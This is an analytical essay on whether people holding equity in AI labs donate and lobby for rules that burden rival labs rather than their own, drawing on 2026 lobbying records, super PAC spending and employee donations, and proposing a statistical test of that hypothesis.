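The evaluators have been useful, though they have had less access than Amodei promised. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast with AI's help, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought neither lab had delivered the full access an employee gets, partly because both had trade secrets to protect.

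### Would a careful lab also wait for the others?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five labs each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the most careful lab stops and nothing else changes, the combined risk falls from about 5% to 4%. But that lab's customers and researchers may move to the other four. If that raises each of their risks above 1.25%, the pause increases the combined risk. A pause by all five avoids this problem, so a person with no shares could sensibly support a joint pause but oppose a pause by one lab.

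However, this reasoning works only if rivals become much more dangerous when the careful lab stops, and nobody has measured whether they do. Anthropic's shareholders have an obvious reason to believe it, because they lose money when sales move to a competitor. That shift in sales does not by itself harm the public.

Asking others to join is therefore poor evidence of either motive. A lab's efforts to bring them in are better evidence. Admitting evaluators is one such effort, because no rival will trust an agreement that nobody can check. By contrast, a lab that expects at least one rival to refuse can safely promise to slow down if all the others do. Tech Trenches made this objection to a conditional offer from Anthropic in June, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

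In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. A verified pause that included China would address the first reason but not the other two. Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say explicitly whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone, and presumed he would not.

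If that is right, competition is not Amodei's only reason for carrying on, and a chief executive protecting his company's share price would also oppose the pause. But Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a looser version of the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, and it sets no threshold that an outsider could check.

### Money for groups that want a pause

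Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, reported the accusation.

Coefficient has ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, now works at Anthropic, and Coefficient's biggest donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. The stake that he and his wife moved into a non-profit was worth roughly a twentieth of his estimated fortune at the time. The stake may be worth several times as much now if the non-profit has kept it.

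But a grantmaker may also refuse a campaign group because it thinks a pause is a mistake, or because it doubts that protests will achieve one. A single refusal cannot show which reason applied. It would be stronger evidence if Coefficient also refused groups that used quieter methods to seek rules just as costly to Anthropic. Coefficient did acknowledge in October 2025 that it held a concentrated share of AI safety funding, and it asked other donors to "correct our blind spots".

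Rather than seek a slowdown, Karnofsky wanted to get labs to take "more and more" steps that reduce risk but "don't slow them down". A company will adopt a safeguard that demands little of it without resistance, and its rivals may copy it, whereas a demand to stop may achieve nothing. This argument is about what can succeed, not whether anyone needs to slow down, since Karnofsky had earlier said that he would pause AI development if it were up to him.

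Critics call this argument motivated reasoning because it favours the safety work that costs Anthropic least. The argument also looked weaker by September, when Amodei wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so prevention could keep up.

The argument matters for grants because many Anthropic employees may share it. Karnofsky noted that the company's staff could become "a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might review its safety claims. Transformer wrote that it was reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and MIRI would get little of the money. Either self-interest or the views that led people to join Anthropic would explain this.

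MIRI has published no policy on donations from lab employees, so an Anthropic engineer could donate to it without breaking any announced rule. Charities need not name their donors, so some lab equity may already be reaching such groups without outsiders knowing.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence. Its open letter gathered more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The institute may have some financial interest in AI too. Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, has said that the institute followed a policy similar to his own of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He did not say what the institute had invested in.

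### Jaan Tallinn's account

Tallinn is the clearest example of someone with lab equity who will pay for limits on labs. His published funding priorities have included liability laws, certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch. Several of these would cut the value of any Anthropic shares he still owns.

In an online discussion he accepted that investing in a technology he considers dangerous is open to fair criticism. He gave three reasons for doing it anyway:

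- Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so a refusal would not have stopped Anthropic. He thought it could probably have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better price.
- He gives more when he is richer.
- The world needs his grants most if AI advances quickly.

The last reason makes Tallinn's shares a kind of insurance. They rise if AI advances quickly, giving him more to spend on safety, and fall if a pause succeeds, when he needs the money less. A donor who thinks this way can own part of a lab and still want to slow it down. The insurance fails if Tallinn cannot sell in time, and he said his policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon.

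Another participant in the discussion found that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn does much of his giving, had increased its grants from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn replied that about half of his philanthropy did not appear on the fund's page.

The same participant thought Tallinn's priorities were too soft. The participant argued that proposals such as speed limits and an off-switch were so complicated that labs could go along with them and then find loopholes. Campaigns against new data centres, in contrast, would put real pressure on companies, the participant said. Tallinn thanked the critic and passed the comments to the people revising the list.

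Wei Dai, a computer scientist, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans and feared that a stake would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn had also hesitated over signalling approval, and discussed the investment with Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI before making it. He agreed with a critic that people can reasonably take an investment as an endorsement, but still did not think the world would obviously have been better if he had refused.

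## Where the donations and lobbying money went

In the 2026 elections, Anthropic employees gave most of their publicly recorded political money to candidates and committees that favour regulating AI labs. This counts against the hypothesis that shareholders favour regulating rivals over regulating their own firms. OpenAI's president helped to pay for the largest campaign against such regulation, which supports half of the hypothesis, because a selfish shareholder would oppose rules on his own firm. But much of the money came from anonymous donors, and the records rarely link a sum to a particular rule.

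### Company lobbying

Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*. OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the same six months, nearly double its earlier level, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Older technology companies still spend more. In the second quarter, Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million, while Anthropic spent nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Meta again spent the most in the third quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

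Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia each set a company record for US lobbying spending in the third quarter. The table takes the amounts from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and the lobbying issues from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

| Company | July to September 2026 | Some of the issues it listed |
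|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Export controls, competition policy, responsible AI design, quantum computing |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | Export controls in the AI OVERWATCH Act, AI provisions in a child-safety bill, who pays for data centres' electricity |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | Cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight, copyright, antitrust protection for sharing information |

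Nvidia and Anthropic both listed export controls on their lobbying forms, although they had argued about them in public for more than a year. The forms leave out positions, so they do not show which company wanted tighter controls. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) makes the same point and recommends checking a company's public statements. Those statements can also mislead, since a company may ask for something narrower in private, as Anthropic did with its draft bill in October.

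The forms also give only one total for each quarter, so Anthropic may have spent most of its $2.11 million lobbying on chips, or hardly any of it. Nvidia counts its spending using a definition from the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a watchdog's review of the same quarter, put the three companies' total at $7.5 million, but the amounts in the table add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, but different methods would not change the sum of the same three figures, so POGO may have counted something else as well.

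### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action were about seven times as large as its lobbying bill for the first nine months of the year. It announced the first $20 million on 12 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) listed four policies that it wanted the group to promote:

- transparency about frontier models;
- a strong federal framework, with no override of state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards;
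- export controls on AI chips;
- targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Anthropic said these policies were not "for the benefit of Anthropic as an AI developer" because they would bring it more scrutiny. That is fair for three of them, but chip controls bring it no extra scrutiny and mainly burden its Chinese competitors.

When Anthropic announced another $20 million on 21 July, both parts of the list had grown. Anthropic (2026) now wanted governments to verify labs' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and be able to slow or block dangerous models. It also wanted tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and action against distillation. Neither announcement divided the money between the two kinds of policy, so we can't tell from the $40 million which kind Anthropic valued more.

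Journalists at first assumed that the February gift would pay for election advertising. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had forbidden this. The company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Transformer thought the two months of ambiguity had probably helped Public First Action, because politicians and other donors believed a rich company was backing its campaigns. The July announcement stated the restriction openly and applied it to both gifts, covering federal, state and local elections.

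Despite the restriction, Anthropic's money can still indirectly increase election spending. A 501(c)(4) may do election work as long as this is not its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. In a hypothetical example, a group with $30 million from donors who set no conditions could spend just under $15 million on elections. If a company gave it another $40 million for public education, the group could spend the full $30 million on elections and still stay below half. The company's money would double the amount the group could spend on elections, even though none of it paid for campaign advertisements.

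Anthropic's money could also pay for advertisements that come close to electioneering. Public First Action ran one that began "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and told viewers to call and ask him to stand firm on AI safeguards. It did not tell viewers how to vote, so the tax authorities would not necessarily treat it as political activity.

### Who paid for the campaign advertisements

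Public First Action works with three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, and Public First gives money to both. By 30 September the three had raised about $30 million, excluding transfers among them, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. About $24 million of this came from Public First Action, which does not name its donors. Anthropic employees, including Dario Amodei, gave at least $3.4 million under their own names.

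Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, only $20 million of it from Anthropic, according to an article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Citation Needed's *Public First* describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic, which was not true at midyear if the group's own figures are right. The group's leader, Brad Carson, said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had also donated, but he gave no names or amounts. The unnamed donors behind the advertisements may include many people with lab equity or a few rich people with none.

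The super PACs' spending shows more about their priorities. By 1 December, Jobs and Democracy had spent $18.5 million for or against candidates, including $15 million to support Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* records another $7.9 million spent on Republican races, including $262,625 for advertising that praised Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska for supporting chip controls.

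The Ricketts campaign is the clearest case of the network using election money to reward support for a rule that binds rivals. The terms of Anthropic's corporate gifts ruled out spending them on it. Two Anthropic employees had given Defending Our Values $105,000 directly, and Public First, which gets most of its money from Anthropic staff, had passed on another $300,000. Those sums could have covered the cost, but so could the $7.9 million from Public First Action's unnamed donors. The network spent 57 times as much on Bores as on Ricketts. That gap exaggerates how little the network cared about chips, because it partly reflects how expensive the New York race became.

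Most of the advertisements give little indication of what the donors wanted. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns, many of which never mentioned AI. Affiliates of Public First and of its opponents praised or criticised President Trump depending on which voters they wanted to reach. A voter could have watched several of these advertisements without learning that anyone from an AI company had paid for them.

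Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, as Baeza Garcia reported in July in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). Public First raised about $3.4 million that quarter and sent $3.3 million of it to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), so much of Amodei's money probably helped Bores. Bores had written rules for Amodei's own company, so supporting him is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But the gift was small relative to Amodei's shares, which were worth about $21 billion at the close on 23 November, and the RAISE Act costs Anthropic little.

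### Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future is the main evidence that some people with wealth in AI labs oppose rules on all labs. Launched in August 2025, it wants light regulation under a single national framework that would override state laws on AI, and it tries to defeat politicians who promote stricter rules. Its supporters argue that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

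Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, are among the largest donors to Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that he gave it $25 million and then backed out of a second gift of the same size. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) puts the couple's political giving for the election cycle at $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. If both accounts are right, about half of the $50 million went to other causes.

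The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz also gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Other backers included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, the investor Ron Conway and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Most of these donors invest in many technology companies, so under the economic argument they would be expected to oppose rules on the whole industry.

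Brockman's case is closer to the one the hypothesis describes, although the size of his stake in OpenAI is not public. If he owned 1% of the company and it were worth $1 trillion, his stake would be worth $10 billion. A $25 million gift would then pay for itself if it raised OpenAI's expected value by 0.25%. That bet could make sense for a selfish shareholder with such a large stake, but not for an engineer with a typical one. The calculation does not show that this was Brockman's motive. He may believe that state laws will hold back a technology that does great good, or he may want good relations with the party in power.

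His support also fits only half of the hypothesis, that shareholders oppose regulation of their own firms, since blocking state laws protects OpenAI from rules that would bind it. The group's stated aims do not include chip controls or limits on open-weight models. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm also invests in start-ups that can benefit from open models, which makes them unlikely allies for someone using Leading the Future to burden OpenAI's competitors.

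The group's largest known campaign against one candidate was the $8.1 million it spent against Bores, the author of one AI law, in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so although spending by the two AI networks defeated Bores, it did not elect an opponent of AI regulation.

The defeat also caused trouble at OpenAI. Brockman cancelled his second gift after employees strongly objected, according to NDTV Profit. Since Brockman, OpenAI's president, and some of its staff disagreed, his donations are poor evidence of what the company's other shareholders want. Conway distanced himself from the group in October and said he would not donate again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

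By then both networks had become more cautious. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its network also took a risk in South Carolina, where its Republican arm and a closely linked committee spent a combined $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate, who lost.

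Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because candidates in safe seats would usually win anyway. The winners did not all agree with the donors. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails, and Byron Donalds, whose campaign for governor of Florida received over $2 million of the group's advertising, endorsed state regulation.

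Money spent opposing regulation may still achieve more than the same amount spent supporting it. A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and its opponents need to block it at only one of these stages. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point after the election, saying that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

Elon Musk, who holds a stake in the frontier developer xAI through SpaceX, put more than $445 million into the elections, far more than either network spent. He meets the definition of a lab-equity donor, but he made most of his fortune from cars and rockets, and nothing in these accounts links his gifts to a rule on AI. His spending would make up most of a simple total of lab shareholders' political spending.

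### What employees gave

Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000. OpenAI had nearly twice as many staff on LinkedIn that summer, so donations averaged about $158 per Anthropic employee and about $29 per OpenAI employee.

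Those averages are based on a small number of donors. The Anthropic donors gave an average of more than $12,500 each, which implies that there were only about 70. The three largest gave about a third of the money. Many of OpenAI's biggest donors appeared to work on AI safety, so they may differ a lot from the company's other shareholders.

Transformer's later tracker attributes $5.29 million in contributions to individual Anthropic employees. About three-quarters of that went to super PACs in 14 contributions. Six of these, worth $3.15 million and including Amodei's $1 million, went to Public First. Another six, worth $790,000, went to Dream NYC, and two went to Defending Our Values. AnthroPAC, the company's staff-funded committee, received another 384 contributions worth $360,000. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported in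 April that AnthroPAC would support both parties.

Direct gifts to candidates are the best evidence of employees' own preferences, because each donor picked the recipient. The next table compares gifts from Anthropic staff with Transformer's count of gifts from Google staff.

| Candidate | From Anthropic staff | From Google staff | Best-known AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | $263,000 | $73,800 | Wrote New York's RAISE Act |
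| Scott Wiener | $202,199 | $80,151 | Wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 |
| Manny Rutinel | $191,863 | $41,750 | An architect of Colorado's AI law |
| Pete Ricketts | Not among the largest recipients | $18,500 | Supports chip export controls |

At both companies, the money went mainly to people who had written rules for AI developers in their own states. If employees gave to weaken competitors, someone like Ricketts should have received much more. But he may have received little for other reasons. He is a conservative Republican from Nebraska, while Bores and Wiener ran in New York and San Francisco, where many AI researchers live or have friends. A donor who favours chip controls can also still choose Wiener, because a gift supports everything a candidate stands for.

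The gifts are also weaker evidence of support for self-binding rules than the table suggests. SB 53 and the final version of RAISE require mostly transparency, which places little burden on Anthropic. Of the measures in the table, SB 1047 would have bound Anthropic most, but Newsom vetoed it long before these donations. Anthropic staff who gave to Bores were also opposing a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president, so rivalry with OpenAI may have mattered to some of them. That rivalry explains less about Google's staff, who chose the same three candidates. Shared beliefs or friendships fit that pattern better than an interest in any one lab's share price.

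Anthropic employees gave over $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and committees (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*) while legislators there were considering the safety bill whose stricter version Anthropic had endorsed. Without each recipient's position on that bill, the total is evidence only of interest in the outcome.

Errors in the data could also affect comparisons between companies. Donors report their own employers, and one person was listed as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of gifts despite having left for Anthropic in 2024. A bigger problem is that the FEC records donors' employers but not their shareholdings, and employment is only a rough proxy for ownership. An engineer who leaves Anthropic and keeps her stock counts as an employee of her next company, and a new employee who does not yet own shares counts the same as a colleague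 whose shares are worth a million dollars.

### Policy grants

Most of the Anthropic wealth that reaches AI policy will probably come through charitable grants, but grants are the least informative part of the record on whether shareholders favour regulating rivals over their own firms. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish lists of grants, though the Fund's list leaves out much of Jaan Tallinn's giving. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" label could cover work on almost any safety rule.

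Published grant records usually list the recipient, the amount and a short purpose. That is enough to identify a grant for research on export controls, but many policy groups work on several subjects. If a think tank receives $2 million in general support and has one team studying chip controls and another drafting liability law, outsiders can't tell how much each team received, and the donor may not have cared how the money was split.

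Donor-advised funds hide who gave the money. If an Anthropic employee gave to a think tank through one, a researcher could see that the money had arrived but not that it came from lab equity. Most of Anthropic's pledged shares have yet to fund any grants, so a low donation total today would not show that employees have little interest in policy.

### Why the published totals disagree

Newspapers and watchdogs have published very different totals for AI money in the 2026 elections, largely because they counted different things.

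| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $140 million | Commitments that Leading the Future announced |
| $76 million | Money it had received by 14 October |
| $52 million | Money it had paid out by then, including $47 million to other committees |
| $63 million | Everything Public First says it put into the midterms |
| $26 million | Spending for or against candidates reported by Public First's Democratic and Republican super PACs |
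| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and non-profits |

Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* reports Leading the Future's receipts and payments. It warns that adding a transfer between committees to the advertising it later pays for counts the same dollars twice. The difference between Public First's $63 million and its super PACs' $26 million probably includes issue advertising, staff and gifts to other groups. For example, Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

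The $180 million figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), which treats the donors as a small group seeking favourable policies. The figure is useful for showing how much money the industry has brought into politics. But it is a poor measure of what lab shareholders want, because the total combines Brockman's gifts opposing state laws with Anthropic's gifts supporting stronger safeguards, and mixes companies with executives and investors.

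Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action made a related mistake in October, when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". By late June, groups favouring safeguards had spent nearly $28 million on the elections and groups favouring light regulation $22 million, according to Transformer figures quoted by Fortune (2026). Which side had spent more by the end depends on the measure. Public First's $63 million exceeds the $54 million or more that NDTV Profit reports for Leading the Future, but Leading the Future spent more on campaigns in particular races, with about $27 million in the primaries and $10 million in the general election.

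Transformer's tracker includes campaign spending up to the start of December, but its lists of donors to the Public First super PACs stop at 30 September, so they omit donations from the last five weeks of the campaign. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action for a more lasting problem, its secrecy about its own donors, which also hides who funds its super PACs.

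Leading the Future discloses its main donors, but its spending is harder to trace. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Public First Action's secrecy matters more for the hypothesis because it hides donors, whose motives are in question. If most of its unnamed donors own Anthropic shares, there would be several times as much evidence that lab shareholders will pay to regulate labs as the named gifts provide.

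## How the pattern could be tested

To test whether owning shares in an AI lab changes which rules people donate to support, a researcher has to estimate what the same people would have supported if they had never owned the shares. This is hard because no record shows it, and adding up more donations will not help. The researcher has to rely on similar people who own no such shares, or compare the same people before and after they sell.

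### Score the rules first

The researcher starts with a fixed list, for example every AI bill since 2023 that got a committee hearing in Congress or in five large states, plus every published AI policy grant above $50,000. Without one, anyone who already knows who backed what could easily pick the bills that make the pattern look stronger. The rest could go like this:

1. Remove the names of sponsors, supporters and opponents from each text.
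2. Have at least three coders, working separately, judge what each measure would cost every major lab and that lab's competitors. They give a score for each lab, from −2 (the lab bears nearly all the cost) to +2 (its rivals do).
3. Have different coders score how much the measure would reduce the danger from misused or misaligned AI, and separately the danger of an authoritarian state taking the lead.
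4. Publish the scores and the planned analysis.
5. Only then look up who supported each measure and who paid for the work.

Each lab needs its own score because limits on open-weight models might get +2 for Anthropic and −2 for Meta.

Coders who follow AI policy will recognise SB 1047 even with the names removed. The researcher can ask the coders afterwards to guess who supported the bill, and check whether those who guessed correctly gave different scores. Share prices are another check on the coders, but a weak one. A rule worth $4 billion to Anthropic would move its share price by about 0.3%, which would be hard to detect in a stock that fell 21% in its first few days of trading.

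The coders will disagree fairly often. Four people marked 153 citations in public comments on AI rules, and Tran and colleagues scored their agreement on the location of each citation as 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Predicting whom a law would burden is much harder than finding a citation. If the coders split on a measure, the researcher should label it "mixed" and leave it out of the main test, since averaging +2 and −2 would make it look neutral.

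Grants are harder to score than bills. When a grant gives a think tank general support, coders could score it based on the think tank's published work over the previous two years, and mark the grant as unusable if that work covers too many subjects.

Researchers can take shareholders' positions from testimony, open letters and consultation responses. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) used 505 submissions to a 2020 European Commission consultation. All types of organisation supported some mandatory requirements, but businesses wanted laxer rules than other groups, and the difference was larger in countries with strong commercial AI sectors. The study placed preferences on one scale, from promoting innovation to protecting the public. A test of lab shareholders needs separate scales for rules on competitors and rules on their own firms, because someone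 who wants strict rules for the former and lax rules for the latter would look like a moderate on a single scale.

A study using this kind of data can easily leave out private individuals. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and dropped 10,452 that were too short to contain much evidence, four-fifths of them from individuals. That made sense for a study of evidence, but here it would exclude many of the employees whose views matter. Their software also found only about 65% of authors' affiliations in a test, and about a quarter of those it reported were wrong. A study of lab equity depends on knowing where people work, so someone would have to check the matches by hand.

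### Whom to compare

The company, its executives, its employees and its outside investors need separate analyses. For the individuals, three comparisons are worth making.

| Comparison | What it helps to rule out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lab-equity donors and AI safety donors with no lab equity | That anyone worried about AI would give the same way | Some of the donors without equity avoided the labs on principle |
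| Holders of equity in different labs | That working in AI, or getting rich from it, explains the pattern | Each lab attracts different people |
| Current holders and former staff who have sold | That the lab simply hired people with these views | People choose when to leave and whether to sell |

Comparing labs is probably the most informative test. If Anthropic's shareholders back limits on open-weight models while Meta's oppose them, and otherwise similar people at both firms agree about chip controls, self-interest is a good explanation. If people at both firms back limits that would hurt Meta, self-interest explains their views poorly.

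Former staff are useful for this test only if they no longer depend on the share price. An engineer who has sold her shares may still have pledged shares in a donor-advised fund, and a rise in their price would increase the amount she can give.

### The model

The researcher can combine these comparisons in one equation:

> support = β × (equity × rival incidence) + γ × (risk belief × safety value) + donor effect + policy effect + error

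*Support* is 1 if a donor paid for or publicly backed a measure, and 0 otherwise. The variable should have separate versions for payments and statements, since signing a letter takes almost no money or effort.

*Equity* is the size of the donor's stake. An Anthropic founder holds about 1,400 times as many shares as an employee with 0.001% of the company, so the researcher should use the logarithm of the stake, or a few broad bands. Otherwise the seven founders will largely determine the result. *Rival incidence* is the coders' cost score for the donor's lab. If people with more equity lean more towards rules that would impose costs on their rivals, β is positive, as the hypothesis predicts.

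*Risk belief* is how seriously the donor takes a danger, and *safety value* is how much the coders think the measure would reduce it. If donors support measures that reduce the dangers they take seriously, γ is positive.

The *donor effect* accounts for people who support almost everything or almost nothing. The *policy effect* accounts for widely popular measures, such as chip controls, which have support in both American parties. With both included, the model tests whether a donor prefers one measure to another more strongly than other donors do. The *error* covers everything else, such as a friendship with a candidate.

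Researchers still need to measure beliefs when the model includes a donor effect, because a belief can raise support for some AI rules and lower it for others. Someone who fears China supports chip controls more strongly and may support a pause less. If such people are more likely to own lab equity and the model omits their beliefs, β will include the effect of their fear of China.

Omitting beliefs can also hide a real effect of equity. Suppose lab shareholders worry more than other people about misaligned AI, and the coders think that mandatory tests and pauses do most to reduce that danger. These worries would push shareholders towards self-binding rules, so a model that omitted them could find no effect of equity even if owning shares pushed people away from such rules. The model therefore needs a separate belief term for each of the two dangers.

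The researcher also has to measure what donors believed before they received any shares. If owning equity gradually persuades people that an American lead is essential, a researcher who surveyed donors today would mistake a result of the bias for an independent belief. Old blog posts, earlier donations and job applications are better sources. Dario Amodei left such a record in 2017, but most engineers probably have not left one.

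### A worked test

A researcher could, for example, find 100 people who own equity in an AI lab and 100 similar people who do not, and record which kinds of policy work each person has paid for.

| | Fund rival-binding work | Fund self-binding work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equity holders | 60 | 20 | 40 points |
| 100 similar people without equity | 50 | 30 | 20 points |

Shareholders and non-shareholders both prefer work that would bind rivals, so this preference alone proves little about shareholders. The relevant evidence is that shareholders' preference is 20 points stronger, a gap statisticians call a difference in differences.

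Chance alone could produce some of it. If the researcher treats the four shares as independent, the standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is:

> √[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 100] ≈ 0.093, or about 9 points

The usual 95% range then runs from 2 to 38 points. It excludes zero, though only just.

But the shares are not independent, because each row describes the same 100 people twice. A donor can fund both kinds of work, one or neither, and the table does not show how many people are in each group. If everyone who funds self-binding work also funds rival-binding work, the standard error falls to 6.3 points. If nobody funds both, it rises to 11.8, and the range widens to between −3 and 43. The researcher can easily solve this by calculating each person's difference before averaging.

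The donors' choices may not be independent either. If donors come in groups of ten who share an adviser, and the choices of any two people in a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 9-point standard error grows to nearly 13 points and the result could easily be due to chance.

A study with an 80% chance of detecting a true 20-point effect would need about 170 people in each group if the shares were independent, or about 275 if nobody funded both kinds of work. Public records from early 2026 imply only about 70 named political donors at Anthropic.

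Even a much larger sample would not remove the bias that arises if shareholders and others hold different beliefs. Suppose that people who put an American lead over China first fund rival-binding work 70% of the time and self-binding work 10% of the time, whether or not they own equity. The figures for everyone else are 30% and 50%. If 75 of the 100 holders and 50 of the others put the American lead first, these rates produce exactly the table above. The entire 20-point difference would then be due to the holders' beliefs rather than to any effect of owning shares.

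### How economists separated interest from other motives

Corporate charity poses a similar problem. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues studied 324 charitable foundations attached to large American companies from 1998 to 2014. In one example, Walmart's foundation donated $6,000 in 2010 to a charity named after Congressman Joe Baca. Baca sat on the House Financial Services Committee, and Walmart was fighting the card companies over fees at the time.

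A single gift cannot show a pattern. For each company and congressional district, the researchers therefore counted how many of the company's main lobbying issues came before the local representative's committees. Then they checked whether the company's foundation gave more to charities in that district when the count went up. They compared each foundation's giving to the same district over time, so a bank's long-standing generosity to New York could not produce the result.

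In their strictest version, a 1% rise in the count went with 0.04% more charitable giving and about 0.64% more giving by the company's political action committee (PAC). If PAC gifts are entirely political, as they assumed, the ratio of the two figures gives the political share of corporate charity, 6.3%. In 2014 that share would have been $1.13 billion, about two and a half times annual PAC contributions.

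The 6.3% estimate would double to 12.6% if a committee seat raised the value of PAC money by twice as much as it raised the value of charity. The basic finding is more reliable because other evidence in the study supports it. Charity and PAC money both fell when a representative left Congress, then recovered as the successor gained seniority. Foundations were also more likely to support a non-profit with a politician on its board when that politician's committees dealt with their company's business.

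*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), by much the same team, then examined what the recipients did. It linked grants from company foundations with public comments on proposed rules from 2003 to 2016. American agencies must invite such comments on most proposed rules, and officials may trust a non-profit more than a company. A grant in the same or the previous year raised the chance that a company and its grantee would comment on the same rule by 76%, or by 46% in the strictest version. These increases are relative to a low baseline, as an average pair commented on the same rule in only 0.175% of years.

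Company and grantee comments also became slightly more alike after a grant, by between 3% and 6.5% of a standard deviation, though some of these estimates were only weakly significant. A separate check found no sign that grantees were using the same words to argue against their donors. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was 16% of a standard deviation more similar to the company's comment. In the strictest version of the analysis, grants made after the comments showed no link with commenting, so a permanent similarity between company and grantee is less likely to explain the pattern.

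Bertrand and colleagues offered two interpretations. Grantees may change their comments to please donors, or donors may fund groups that already agree with them on a particular rule. In one of their examples, Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, a non-profit that works on housing and credit for poorer families. The next year both argued that a proposed rule would stop some people from getting a mortgage. The institute had its own good reasons to say so, and the researchers did not accuse anyone of deception. But officials who don't know about the money may give the institute's comment too much weight.

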